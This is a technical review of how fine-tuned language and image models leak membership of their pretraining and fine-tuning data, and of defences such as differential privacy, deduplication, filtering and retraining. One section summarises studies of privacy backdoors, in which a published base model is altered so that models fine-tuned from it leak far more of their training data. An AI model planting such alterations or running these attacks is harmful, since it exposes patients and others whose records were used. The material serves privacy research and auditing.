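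## How the base model makes the fine-tuning data easier to detect

Fine-tuning usually leaves a stronger trace of its data than pretraining does, and an attacker who has the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned model to find that trace. For example, an attacker will probably fail to detect a clinic's letter that appeared once in the web crawl used to pretrain a language model, but has a much better chance if the clinic used the letter for fine-tuning.

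### Why fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers usually make more passes over them in training, so each record has more influence on the weights. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training overwrites its effects.

*SOFT* reports the results of ten membership tests on Llama-3.2-3B before and after it was fine-tuned on texts from six sources. On five of the sources, the average AUC was about 0.5 before fine-tuning and between 0.77 and 0.86 afterwards. The best test, which divides the model's loss on a text by a reference model's loss, reached about 0.95 on all six. On the sixth source, GitHub code, the average was already 0.63 before fine-tuning. A blind baseline scored between 0.65 and 0.70 there, so the member and non-member code differed from the start.

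The same researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A single pass over the data made members much easier to detect, and leakage grew with more passes and with larger models. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found more leakage from larger models. They updated every weight of four GPT-2 models for five passes over Wikipedia text. A plain loss test then had an AUC of 0.60 for the smallest model and 0.99 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. Elsewhere they give 0.89 and 0.98 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its magnitude. When they used LoRA instead, the test did no better than guessing on any of the GPT-2 models but reached an AUC of 0.79 on Llama-2-7B.

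Members of larger fine-tuning datasets are harder to detect. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* trained a new output layer on CIFAR-100 photographs for a model pretrained on ImageNet. At a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA found 97% of members when the dataset had eight photographs per class, 42% when it had 64, and 19% when it had 256.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

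The simplest way to use the base model is as a reference model. For a text x with n tokens, the tester calculates the average gain in log-probability per token:

gain(x) = [log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)] / n.

As with any reference model, the subtraction corrects for how predictable the text is. Here it also removes most of the effect of pretraining on x, because both models share that effect. A large gain is therefore evidence that x was in the fine-tuning data, even if x was in the pretraining data too. The test can still miss a text that the base model had already memorized, because fine-tuning could hardly make it more probable.

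Suppose a woman's message to her clinic has 50 tokens. The base model's average loss on it is 3.2, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 4%. After fine-tuning, the loss is 2.3 and the typical probability is 10%, so the loss has fallen by 0.9 per token. The loss also falls on messages the clinic left out of the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning teaches the model how patients write. If those falls follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 2% of them are at least as large as the fall for her message.

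A shadow model can help rule out those false alarms. The tester fine-tunes the same base model on only other patients' messages and compares the clinic's model with the shadow model instead.

| Message | In the clinic's data | Loss, base model | Loss, clinic's model | Loss, shadow model | Gain over base | Gain over shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about epilepsy medication | Yes | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
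| Short note of thanks | No | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Request for a repeat prescription | No | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

A tester who used only the clinic's model would rate the woman's message the least likely of the three to be a member, because it has the highest loss. With the base model as a reference, the message ties with the prescription request. It stands out as the most likely member only when the shadow model is the reference.

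In Hou and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the base model's loss often made the test worse. When they trained only the output layer of Llama-2-7B, the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.68 on sentences written from structured facts and from 0.82 to 0.72 on news summaries, but hardly changed it on Wikipedia text. The base model may still be a good reference. The team took members from each dataset's training split and non-members from its test split. If the non-members were already harder to predict before fine-tuning, the plain loss test would separate the groups without detecting membership, and subtracting the base model's loss would remove that false signal. A tester can check for this by running the plain loss test on the base model.

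### Similar and dissimilar data in the Pythia benchmark

In their June 2026 benchmark, Marek and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference and tested whether fine-tuning data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on books, code and emails like those in the Pile, its pretraining collection. They also fine-tuned it on two datasets unlike the Pile, one of English chat dialogues with summaries and the other of German Wikipedia articles. Their main attack, RMIA, compares a text's loss under the target model with its loss under a reference model, then ranks that result among those for many other texts.

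The table gives the average AUC when the attacker had one shadow model fine-tuned from the same base.

| Method | Similar data, no DP | Similar, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 | Dissimilar data, no DP | Dissimilar, ε = 8 | Dissimilar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
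| Output layer only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Without DP, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly in every case except LoRA on the dialogues, where the AUC was 0.86. An attacker who used the public base model as the reference also did well against most models trained without DP, but at ε = 8 that attacker's average AUC was only 0.52 to 0.58 on similar data and about 0.5 on dissimilar data.

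Marek and colleagues conclude that, under the same privacy guarantee, fine-tuning data leaks more the closer it is to the pretraining data. At ε = 8, the average across the four methods was 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for dissimilar data. They found gaps in the same direction for two smaller Pythia models.

The results for individual methods are less consistent. At ε = 8, similar data leaked far more with prefix tuning and slightly more with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but much less when only the output layer was trained. Without prefix tuning, the average is 0.74 on similar data and 0.76 on dissimilar data, so the overall gap depends on that method. At ε = 0.1, similar data leaked less with LoRA and prefix tuning. The claim has stronger support when the base model is the reference, since every method scored higher on similar data at ε = 8, though by at most 0.07.

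The two dissimilar datasets also gave different results. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.78 for the dialogues, about the same as for the books and emails, but 0.67 for German Wikipedia. Marek and colleagues measured the dialogues as only slightly further from the Pile than the emails, so these results are consistent with similarity having a gradual effect.

Training settings can matter more than similarity. In the main comparison, LoRA scored 0.59 on German Wikipedia at ε = 8, but another LoRA run on the same data with the same guarantee scored 0.77 in a separate search over training settings. Marek and colleagues chose the settings separately for each task, including the number of passes, which could be from 1 to 32. Differences between datasets may therefore partly reflect how long the models trained.

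Some of the scores are also too high to take at face value. If δ is negligible, a DP guarantee limits the AUC to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 0.525 for ε = 0.1. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.75 on similar data at that setting, and on books and code it scored slightly higher than at ε = 8. With the base model as the reference, the average was 0.51, which is within the limit, so the excess seems to come from the comparison with the shadow model. The shadow model trained on a different split of the same dataset. If that split included the test's non-members, the attack would also pick up what the shadow model had learned about them. Marek and colleagues also report the best result from a search over the attack's settings, which tends to raise every score. Until someone explains the excess, small differences between methods in this table don't mean much.

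### Why unseen text from the same source leaks as much

The benchmark included two sets of books from the same source, only one of which was in Pythia's pretraining data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each set and tested for membership in the fine-tuning data. At ε = 8, the results were almost identical for the two sets.

| Method | Books in the pretraining data | Books left out of it |
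|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Output layer only | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If memorizing passages during pretraining made them easier to detect after fine-tuning, the first set should have leaked more. But this test would tend to hide such an effect, because the target and shadow models start from the same base weights, and comparing them largely cancels out what they share. The results therefore show that a record's presence in the pretraining data made little difference to this attack, but pretraining may still have left a trace of the record in the model.

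General skill with a kind of text may be what carries over from the base model. A model with good representations of English fiction has little left to learn about English or novels, so more of what it learns from a passage is specific to that passage, such as its characters' names, and those details separate members from non-members. By contrast, a model that is still learning German improves on all German text, including text it never trained on. This explanation fits the averages but not the results for output-layer training, and the benchmark didn't measure what the models had learned.

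Checking whether the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data isn't enough for a developer. If the base model trained on many other emails, a company can't assume its own emails are safe just because they were never in the pretraining data. Pythia trained on most of its data about once, so the results might differ for a passage that the base model had trained on many times.

In the image experiments of the *Empirical Comparison*, similarity between the pre-training and fine-tuning data had no clear effect on detection. The researchers fine-tuned the same ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 and on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. At an FPR of 1%, LiRA found 10% of members in both datasets with 256 images per class, and 4% in both with 2,048. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different numbers of classes.

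### Overlap shapes learning and repetition shapes memorization

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied verbatim memorization instead of membership. They fine-tuned several open models for one pass on a million sequences from each of six sources. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded sequences that the base model could already recite. The share of sequences that Pythia 1.4B memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for Enron emails.

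Before fine-tuning, researchers measured the base model's loss on each sequence and how far that loss fell after a single training step on that sequence alone. A classifier used these and similar measurements to predict which sequences the fine-tuned model would memorize, with an AUC of at least 0.9 in most cases. A developer who has the base model can therefore identify many of the records most likely to be memorized before fine-tuning.

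They then sorted the sequences into four groups by how easily the base model learned them. For each sequence, they counted how often runs of eight tokens from its second half also occurred in the Pile and elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. These are the median counts for a collection of mathematical web pages.

| How the base model learned the sequence | Matches in the Pile | Matches in the fine-tuning data, if memorized | Matches in the fine-tuning data, if not memorized |
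|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss from the start | 1,800 | 199 | 148 |
| Higher loss that fell quickly | 19 | 4,700 | 35 |
| Higher loss that fell moderately | 13 | 3,300 | 21 |
| Higher loss that fell slowly | 10 | 1,500 | 38 |

The more wording a sequence shared with the pretraining data, the more easily the base model learned it. But among sequences that the model learned about equally easily, the memorized ones shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Most of the other sources showed a similar pattern. Among the Enron emails, however, the memorized ones had fewer eight-token matches, perhaps because so many emails share headers and disclaimers, but they had more 32-token matches.

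These are correlations, but Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of repetition directly in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They put the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2-2B, varying the number of copies, and then gave the model the text that came before each one. With one copy, the model produced none of them. It produced 36% with five copies, 90% with ten, and 98% with fifty.

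Other models needed more repetition. In a larger experiment with different addresses and numbers at each repetition level, Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of them at ten copies and 62% at fifty, while LLaMA-3.2-1B had already reached 64% at ten. A tester therefore can't assume that a repetition level safe for one base model is safe for another.

As in Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiments, membership scores poorly predicted which records a model would reproduce. Across the models trained without differential privacy, a score based on loss predicted reproduction with an AUC of 0.69, and a newer membership test did so with an AUC of only 0.54.

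Verbatim memorization also increases with model size. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same data. The share of sequences memorized grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the source. A model ten times larger would therefore memorize about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences.

### Which attacks work best

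The October 2025 *Empirical Comparison* ran seven attacks on fine-tuned image models, and LiRA was the strongest in most settings. With 64 CIFAR-100 photographs per class, LiRA found 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RMIA found 20%, and an attack that compares a photograph's loss with the losses of known non-members found almost none. LiRA needed about 64 shadow models, and more made little difference.

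LiRA missed some leakage that the Inverse Hessian Attack detected. On PatchCamelyon with 65,536 images per class, LiRA found 1% of members at an FPR of 1%, which is no better than guessing, while the Inverse Hessian Attack found 4%. The Inverse Hessian Attack requires the model's weights and every training record except the one being tested, so few outsiders could run it, but an auditor inside the company could.

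The researchers also conclude that which weights are updated makes little difference to the strongest attacks. Their results for very small datasets don't fit that conclusion well. With 16 CIFAR-10 photographs per class, LiRA found 51% of members at an FPR of 1% when they trained only the output layer and 98% when they updated every weight. That gap is too large to ignore, even though the results varied a lot between runs.

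In the *SOFT* experiments on language models, attacks that used a reference model generally worked better than those that didn't. Marek and colleagues found that the best reference was a shadow model fine-tuned from the same base on similar data, followed by the base model itself. Models with a different architecture or different pretraining data were usually worse.

The same attack can give very different results for the same fine-tuning method. With Llama-2-7B, Hou and colleagues found an AUC of at most 0.62 for prefix tuning, and they recommend prompt-based methods as better for privacy. Marek and colleagues found 0.92 to 0.97 for prefix tuning without differential privacy. Both studies used the base model as the reference, so a weak attack can't explain the difference. Hou and colleagues used a prefix of 5 vectors, while Marek and colleagues used one of 64, and a longer prefix can store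 more information about the training data. The models and training settings also differed, so a developer should test the actual prefix instead of assuming that prefix tuning protects privacy.

### When someone has altered the base model

Anyone can upload a model to a public site, so a malicious publisher could alter a base model to make it leak more of the data that other people later use to fine-tune it. The publisher would only need to query the fine-tuned model, without seeing that data or controlling the fine-tuning.

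*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) and *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference altering the base model could make. The table compares the share of members found after fine-tuning an ordinary base model and an altered one.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | FPR | TPR, ordinary base | TPR, altered base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 1% | 18.8% | 50.3% |
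| Wen and colleagues | Personal details (ai4Privacy) | 1% | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Medical records (MIMIC-IV) | 1% | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Medical text (PubMed) | 0.01% | 0.52% | 68.33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Penn Treebank | 0.01% | 2.58% | 92.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | Enron emails | 0.01% | 0.30% | 2.40% |

Suppose that 1% of the candidate medical records were members. Of the records that the attack flagged, about 2% would be members with the ordinary base model, compared with about 49% with the altered one.

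The increase varied widely, from less than threefold for ImageNet to about 130-fold for PubMed. Wen and colleagues ran their main language-model experiments on a model with only 125 million weights, so the results don't show how well the alteration would work on a much larger one. In their main threat model, the attacker also has to choose the records of interest before publishing the base model. This suits someone checking whether a company trained on particular documents, but not someone looking for information about strangers.

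An ordinary quality check might not reveal the alteration. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the model built on the altered base was 74.8% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the model built on the unaltered one. Liu and colleagues advise developers to download only verified, official models, which protects against altered copies but not against a dishonest original publisher. A tester who doubts a copy's origin can fine-tune it and a copy from the original developer on the same harmless data, then compare the leakage. If the alteration targets particular records, however, a test on other data may miss it.

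## Reducing the leakage and what each measure protects

A protective measure can act on the data before training, on pretraining, on fine-tuning, or on the finished model's output. That stage largely determines whose records it protects. A developer who uses differential privacy (DP) only in fine-tuning can truthfully say that they trained with DP, but this is easy to misread because nothing limits what the model reveals about the pretraining data.

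### Differential privacy in fine-tuning

With frozen features, DP fine-tuning limits how much any one fine-tuning record can affect the new output layer. It doesn't change the base model's representations, so any trace of a pretraining photograph in them remains.

Abascal and colleagues ran their indirect attack, TMI, on image models whose output layers they had trained with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. The base models had been trained on CIFAR-100 without DP.

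| Fine-tuning task | Guarantee in fine-tuning | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse CIFAR-100 labels | None | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| Coarse CIFAR-100 labels | ε = 1 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Coarse CIFAR-100 labels | ε = 0.5 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.5 | 2.1% | 6.6% |

At ε = 0.5, a strict setting, the attack on the coarse-label models still found 33 times as many members as guessing would. Halving ε from 1 to 0.5 made no clear difference, as expected if the guarantee doesn't apply to the photographs under attack. Abascal and colleagues attribute the small drop in the attack's success to the models becoming worse at their new task. The added noise also makes the output layers vary more between shadow models, which would make the trace harder to detect.

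Language models show the same pattern. Pythia 1B kept most of its memorized passages even after fine-tuning at ε = 0.1. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on new Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles that had been in its pretraining data. Models fine-tuned with and without DP got about the same share of facts right, so the noise had not noticeably affected the model's recall of facts from pretraining.

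### When the same record is in both datasets

A person whose record is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data might expect the fine-tuning guarantee to protect them. For records in the fine-tuning data, differential privacy (DP) limits a membership test's true positive rate (TPR) to e^ε · FPR + δ, where FPR is the false positive rate. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an FPR of 0.1%, the limit is 1.65 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.17%.

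Abascal and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the pretraining photographs to the fine-tuning data, trained the output layer with differential privacy, and ran their attack on those photographs.

| ε in fine-tuning | Limit at 0.1% FPR | Measured TPR | Limit at 1% FPR | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 12.6% |

The attack found about 15 times as many members at the lower FPR as the limit seems to allow. The theorem still holds, because it compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model. Let θ₁ be a base model that trained on a record x, θ₀ one that did not, and F the private fine-tuning procedure. Let D be the fine-tuning data without x, and S the set of fine-tuned models that a test would flag as having trained on x. The guarantee is

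Pr[F(θ₁, D ∪ {x}) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(θ₁, D) ∈ S] + δ.

The probability on the left is the test's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, which gives the limit in the table. But the attack compares models that started from θ₁ with models that started from θ₀. The inequality would need θ₀ on the right-hand side to limit the attack's success, and no theorem about fine-tuning allows that substitution. Pretraining used the gradients of x without clipping or noise, so nothing limits the difference between θ₁ and θ₀.

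The guarantee also sets a minimum for how much of the result comes from pretraining. Rearranging the inequality gives (2.5% − 0.001%) / 1.65, or about 1.5%. If the developer had left these photographs out of the fine-tuning data but kept them in the pretraining data, the same test would still have flagged at least 1.5% of them. This is consistent with the 3.3% found in the experiment without overlap. Training on the photographs again during fine-tuning seems to have added little, as DP is supposed to ensure.

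A developer should therefore state the guarantee as "ε = 0.5 for the fine-tuning data, given this base model". Without "given this base model", people whose records are in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data will expect protection they don't have.

Overlap with the pretraining data can also make private training look better than it is. In *SYNBENCH*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) used language models to produce synthetic versions of nine medical, financial and legal datasets with DP guarantees from ε = 0.5 to ε = 4. They searched for the original records in RedPajama, an open text collection that stood in for the undisclosed pretraining data of the Llama models. Datasets with more overlap tended to yield synthetic text closer to the real text (rank correlation 0.76, p = 0.04).

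With so few datasets, other differences between them could explain the correlation. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public, and a set of sentences from cancer research. As they raised the share of sentences that OLMo 2 had already seen, classifiers trained on the synthetic text improved by up to 3.4%. A hospital whose notes are not on the web should expect somewhat worse results than such benchmarks report.

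Records can appear in pretraining data even when access to them is restricted. PsyTAR, a set of patients' online posts about drug side effects, is available only under a usage agreement, but Sun and colleagues found 9.5% of its samples in RedPajama.

They also tested whether deliberately unusual records could be identified as training members from the synthetic text alone. At ε = 0.5, the attack on one generator exceeded the theoretical limit at some false-positive rates on three datasets. They suggest exposure during pretraining as one possible cause, but the excess appeared only in narrow ranges and could be due to chance. The image experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that overlap defeats the expected protection.

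### Differential privacy in pretraining

If the base model's maker uses DP in pretraining, the guarantee carries over to every model that anyone later fine-tunes from it. Let M be the private pretraining procedure and F any fine-tuning procedure that doesn't use x. For a set S of fine-tuned models, let S′ be the set of base models that F turns into members of S. Then

Pr[F(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S′] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S′] + δ = e^ε · Pr[F(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ,

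where D and D′ are pretraining datasets that differ only in x. If fine-tuning involves random choices, the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore for their average. This is called the post-processing property, and it covers distillation, merging and any attack as well as fine-tuning.

The condition that F doesn't use x is essential. If fine-tuning uses x again with its own DP guarantee, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. With ε = 2 in pretraining and 0.5 in fine-tuning, the total is 2.5 and the limit at an FPR of 0.1% is about 1.2%. If fine-tuning uses x without DP, there is no limit for x.

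The main example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with DP and released openly. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

The unit matters because the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate records. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, though for most sources the number was fewer than three. Each additional sequence containing someone's information adds 2 to the effective ε. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most 0.74% for information in one sequence, 5.5% for two and 40% for three. For four or more, the formula sets no limit.

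DP also makes pretraining less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. Each update to VaultGemma's weights used about 518,000 sequences, and training ran on 2,048 of Google's chips. VaultGemma is still much weaker than a comparable model trained without DP. The table gives scores on school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

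| Model | Weights | DP | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | ε ≤ 2 | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | None | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | None | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google's team says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of DP pretraining. They asked several models to write Wikipedia articles and checked the claims against the real articles. VaultGemma got fewer facts right than the Gemma models trained without DP, and the loss was larger than for models that had only been fine-tuned with DP.

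In return, VaultGemma reproduced no detectable training text. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never produced the next 50, even allowing for small differences. Every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some training text. A weaker model would probably reproduce less text anyway, so this test alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the privacy mechanism, though the formal guarantee holds regardless of the test.

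### Cleaning the data before pretraining

Removing duplicates from the pretraining data takes less compute than training with differential privacy. It also reduces the risk that a model will repeat training text verbatim, which mostly happens with text that appeared many times. It should therefore protect the people whose text appeared most often, both in the base model and in models fine-tuned from it.

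Deduplication does much less for a record that appeared only once. A model is unlikely to recite it, but a membership test may still detect it, especially if pretraining made many passes over the data. Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as the same address in two differently worded messages. Deduplication and DP work well together, since a record's effective ε grows with each extra copy.

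A filter removes only the personal data it recognizes. Google filtered some personal information out of the training data for Gemma 2, but the model still recited training text. The test covered all kinds of text, so it doesn't show how much of the recited text was personal. Automatic blurring missed many faces in the web images that Hong and colleagues audited. Filtering is worthwhile because it removes some records completely, but the model's maker can't guarantee protection for the records the filter misses.

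### Choosing what fine-tuning changes

Updating more layers weakened the indirect attack in the image experiments but didn't stop it. It can also put the fine-tuning data at greater risk. When Marek and colleagues compared models that predicted GitHub code equally well, the membership attack had an AUC of 0.60 with LoRA and 0.83 with full fine-tuning. A developer who updates every weight to obscure the pretraining data might therefore make their own customers' data easier to detect.

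Prefix tuning only slightly reduced Pythia 1B's reproduction of pretraining text, and the effect lasts only while the prefix is attached. It is also a doubtful way to protect the fine-tuning data. Marek and colleagues planted made-up strings in that data and found prefix tuning the most vulnerable method, although in their discussion they call it the least vulnerable to extraction. At ε = 0.1, the average exposure of the planted strings was about 1.44, the value expected from a random ranking.

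*SOFT* proposes a defence that changes the fine-tuning data. The developer fine-tunes briefly, uses the losses to find the records most vulnerable to membership attacks, replaces them with paraphrases and continues training. In the paper's experiments, this made it harder to detect which records had been used for fine-tuning while keeping the model useful. But a paraphrase of a patient's note can still contain the diagnosis. The method also offers no formal guarantee and does not protect the pretraining data.

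### Restricting what the model returns

Returning fewer scores makes the indirect attack harder, because TMI uses the scores for every label. A service could also return only labels. Label-only membership attacks exist, but none of the experiments described here tested one on the pretraining data of a fine-tuned classifier. A label alone probably reveals less per query than scores do, and the service can also limit the number of queries. Restricting outputs or queries doesn't help once someone has the weights.

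An output filter compares generated text with a list of protected passages and blocks matches. It can stop exact copies from any stage of training, but it doesn't remove anything from the weights, and changing a few words may be enough to get past it. A filter can also create a new membership test. If an attacker can get the model to repeat a supplied passage, and the filter blocks only training text, a blocked answer shows that the passage was in the training data.

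The host must also run the filter on every fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning can bring back text that alignment training had suppressed.

### Deleting a record after training

If someone persuades the base model's maker to delete their record and retrain, the new base model contains no trace of it, but models already fine-tuned from the old one don't change. Each has its own copy of the weights or depends on a copy of the old base model that its developer already downloaded.

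To remove the record's influence everywhere, every developer would have to fine-tune again from the new base model. Old LoRA matrices moved to the new base may still carry some of that influence, because the developer trained them on top of the old weights. They may also work poorly with the new weights. Students distilled from the old model may carry some of the record's influence too.

The maker can prepare for this by keeping a list of customers who fine-tuned the model and requiring them to replace it when asked. For models on a public download site, the maker usually can't find every copy. DP pretraining avoids much of the problem because it limits each record's influence before anyone copies the model.

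### What a developer can do alone

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model controls the fine-tuning data, the training method and the service that customers use, but the base model's maker controls the measures that most directly protect the pretraining data.

| Measure | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data before pretraining | Less recitation, no guarantee | No protection | Base model's maker |
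| DP pretraining | Formal guarantee | No protection | Base model's maker |
| DP fine-tuning | No guarantee | Formal guarantee, given the base model | Developer |
| Updating more layers | Weaker indirect attack | Possibly more exposed | Developer with the weights |
| Paraphrasing exposed records | No protection | Harder to detect, no guarantee | Developer |
| Returning fewer scores | Weaker indirect attack | Weaker attacks | Whoever runs the service |
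| Filtering output | Blocks exact copies | Blocks exact copies | Whoever runs the service |
| Deleting a record and retraining the base | Protects only new models | No protection | Maker, then every developer |

The tools for the developer's part are available. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a complete DP fine-tuning workflow for Google's Gemma models using JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma. Its stated aim is to protect specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction, so it doesn't make an ordinary Gemma model's pretraining private.

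The developer also needs information from the maker. Checking for overlap requires searching the pretraining data, which is possible only if the maker publishes it or runs the search on request. A sound test for inherited leakage needs known members and comparable non-members, which usually only the maker can supply. Developers who can't get either should say they haven't measured the risk to the pretraining data, instead of reporting the ε of their own fine-tuning run.

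### EU data protection law

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a developer's legal position depends largely on whether the downloaded model counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, says regulators should decide this case by case. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model still contains personal data that its maker processed unlawfully, a developer who deploys it may also be held responsible. According to Velli (2024), regulators should consider whether that developer checked how the model was made. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if the model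 was truly anonymous before deployment, the maker's breach should not make its later use unlawful. The rules may soon change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a position that would expressly let companies rely on "legitimate interest", without consent, to process personal data when developing or operating AI. The position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027.

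### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital has notes on 100,000 patients and wants a language model to draft discharge summaries for its doctors. It can download a public base model that was pretrained without differential privacy. Staff should first try the base model with written instructions and a few invented examples. If the drafts are good enough, the hospital doesn't need to fine-tune, and no patient's notes enter the weights.

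The hospital can do little to protect the people in the pretraining data, because the base model is already public. Using VaultGemma instead wouldn't remove that model from the web, and it would probably make the drafts much worse. The hospital should therefore concentrate on protecting its patients' privacy.

A reasonable choice is LoRA with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with each patient as the unit of protection. At an FPR of 0.1%, a membership test could then find at most about 0.27% of patients. If the software treated each note as a separate record, a patient with five notes would have an effective ε of 5, and the limit would rise to about 15%. To avoid this, the hospital can clip the combined gradient of all of a patient's notes, or use at most five notes per patient and set ε = 0.2 for each note.

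The hospital should keep the LoRA matrices private, let only staff use the model, and return only text. These steps limit the attacks an outsider can try. The differential privacy guarantee would hold even if the weights leaked.

Before training, the hospital sets aside 10,000 patients at random. Afterwards it runs its strongest membership test on them and on 10,000 patients from the fine-tuning data. At an FPR of 0.1%, the test should flag about ten of the patients set aside and no more than about 27 of those from the fine-tuning data. If it flags 100 patients from the fine-tuning data, the DP software may have a fault, or some patients may have notes under several record numbers.

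This test can't detect a problem caused by overlap with the pretraining data, because the patients set aside are as likely as the others to appear in it. If the maker has published that data, the hospital should search it for passages from its notes and leave any matches out of the fine-tuning data. A patient who described the same illness on a public forum may still be at risk through the base model, and the hospital can't change that through fine-tuning.

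A model fine-tuned with DP may not be accurate enough. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of its claims were correct without DP and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for the base model. With DP, the model learned a fact only after training on it several times. Accuracy may fall less for discharge summaries, because the prompt can supply the facts about each patient and fine-tuning only has to teach a format that thousands of notes share.

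Doctors should check the facts in a sample of drafts, because a model's average loss can be misleading. In the GPT-J experiments, models trained with DP often predicted the text better while getting more facts wrong. If the private model's drafts are no more accurate or useful than the prompted base model's, the hospital should use the base model and leave its patients' notes out of training.
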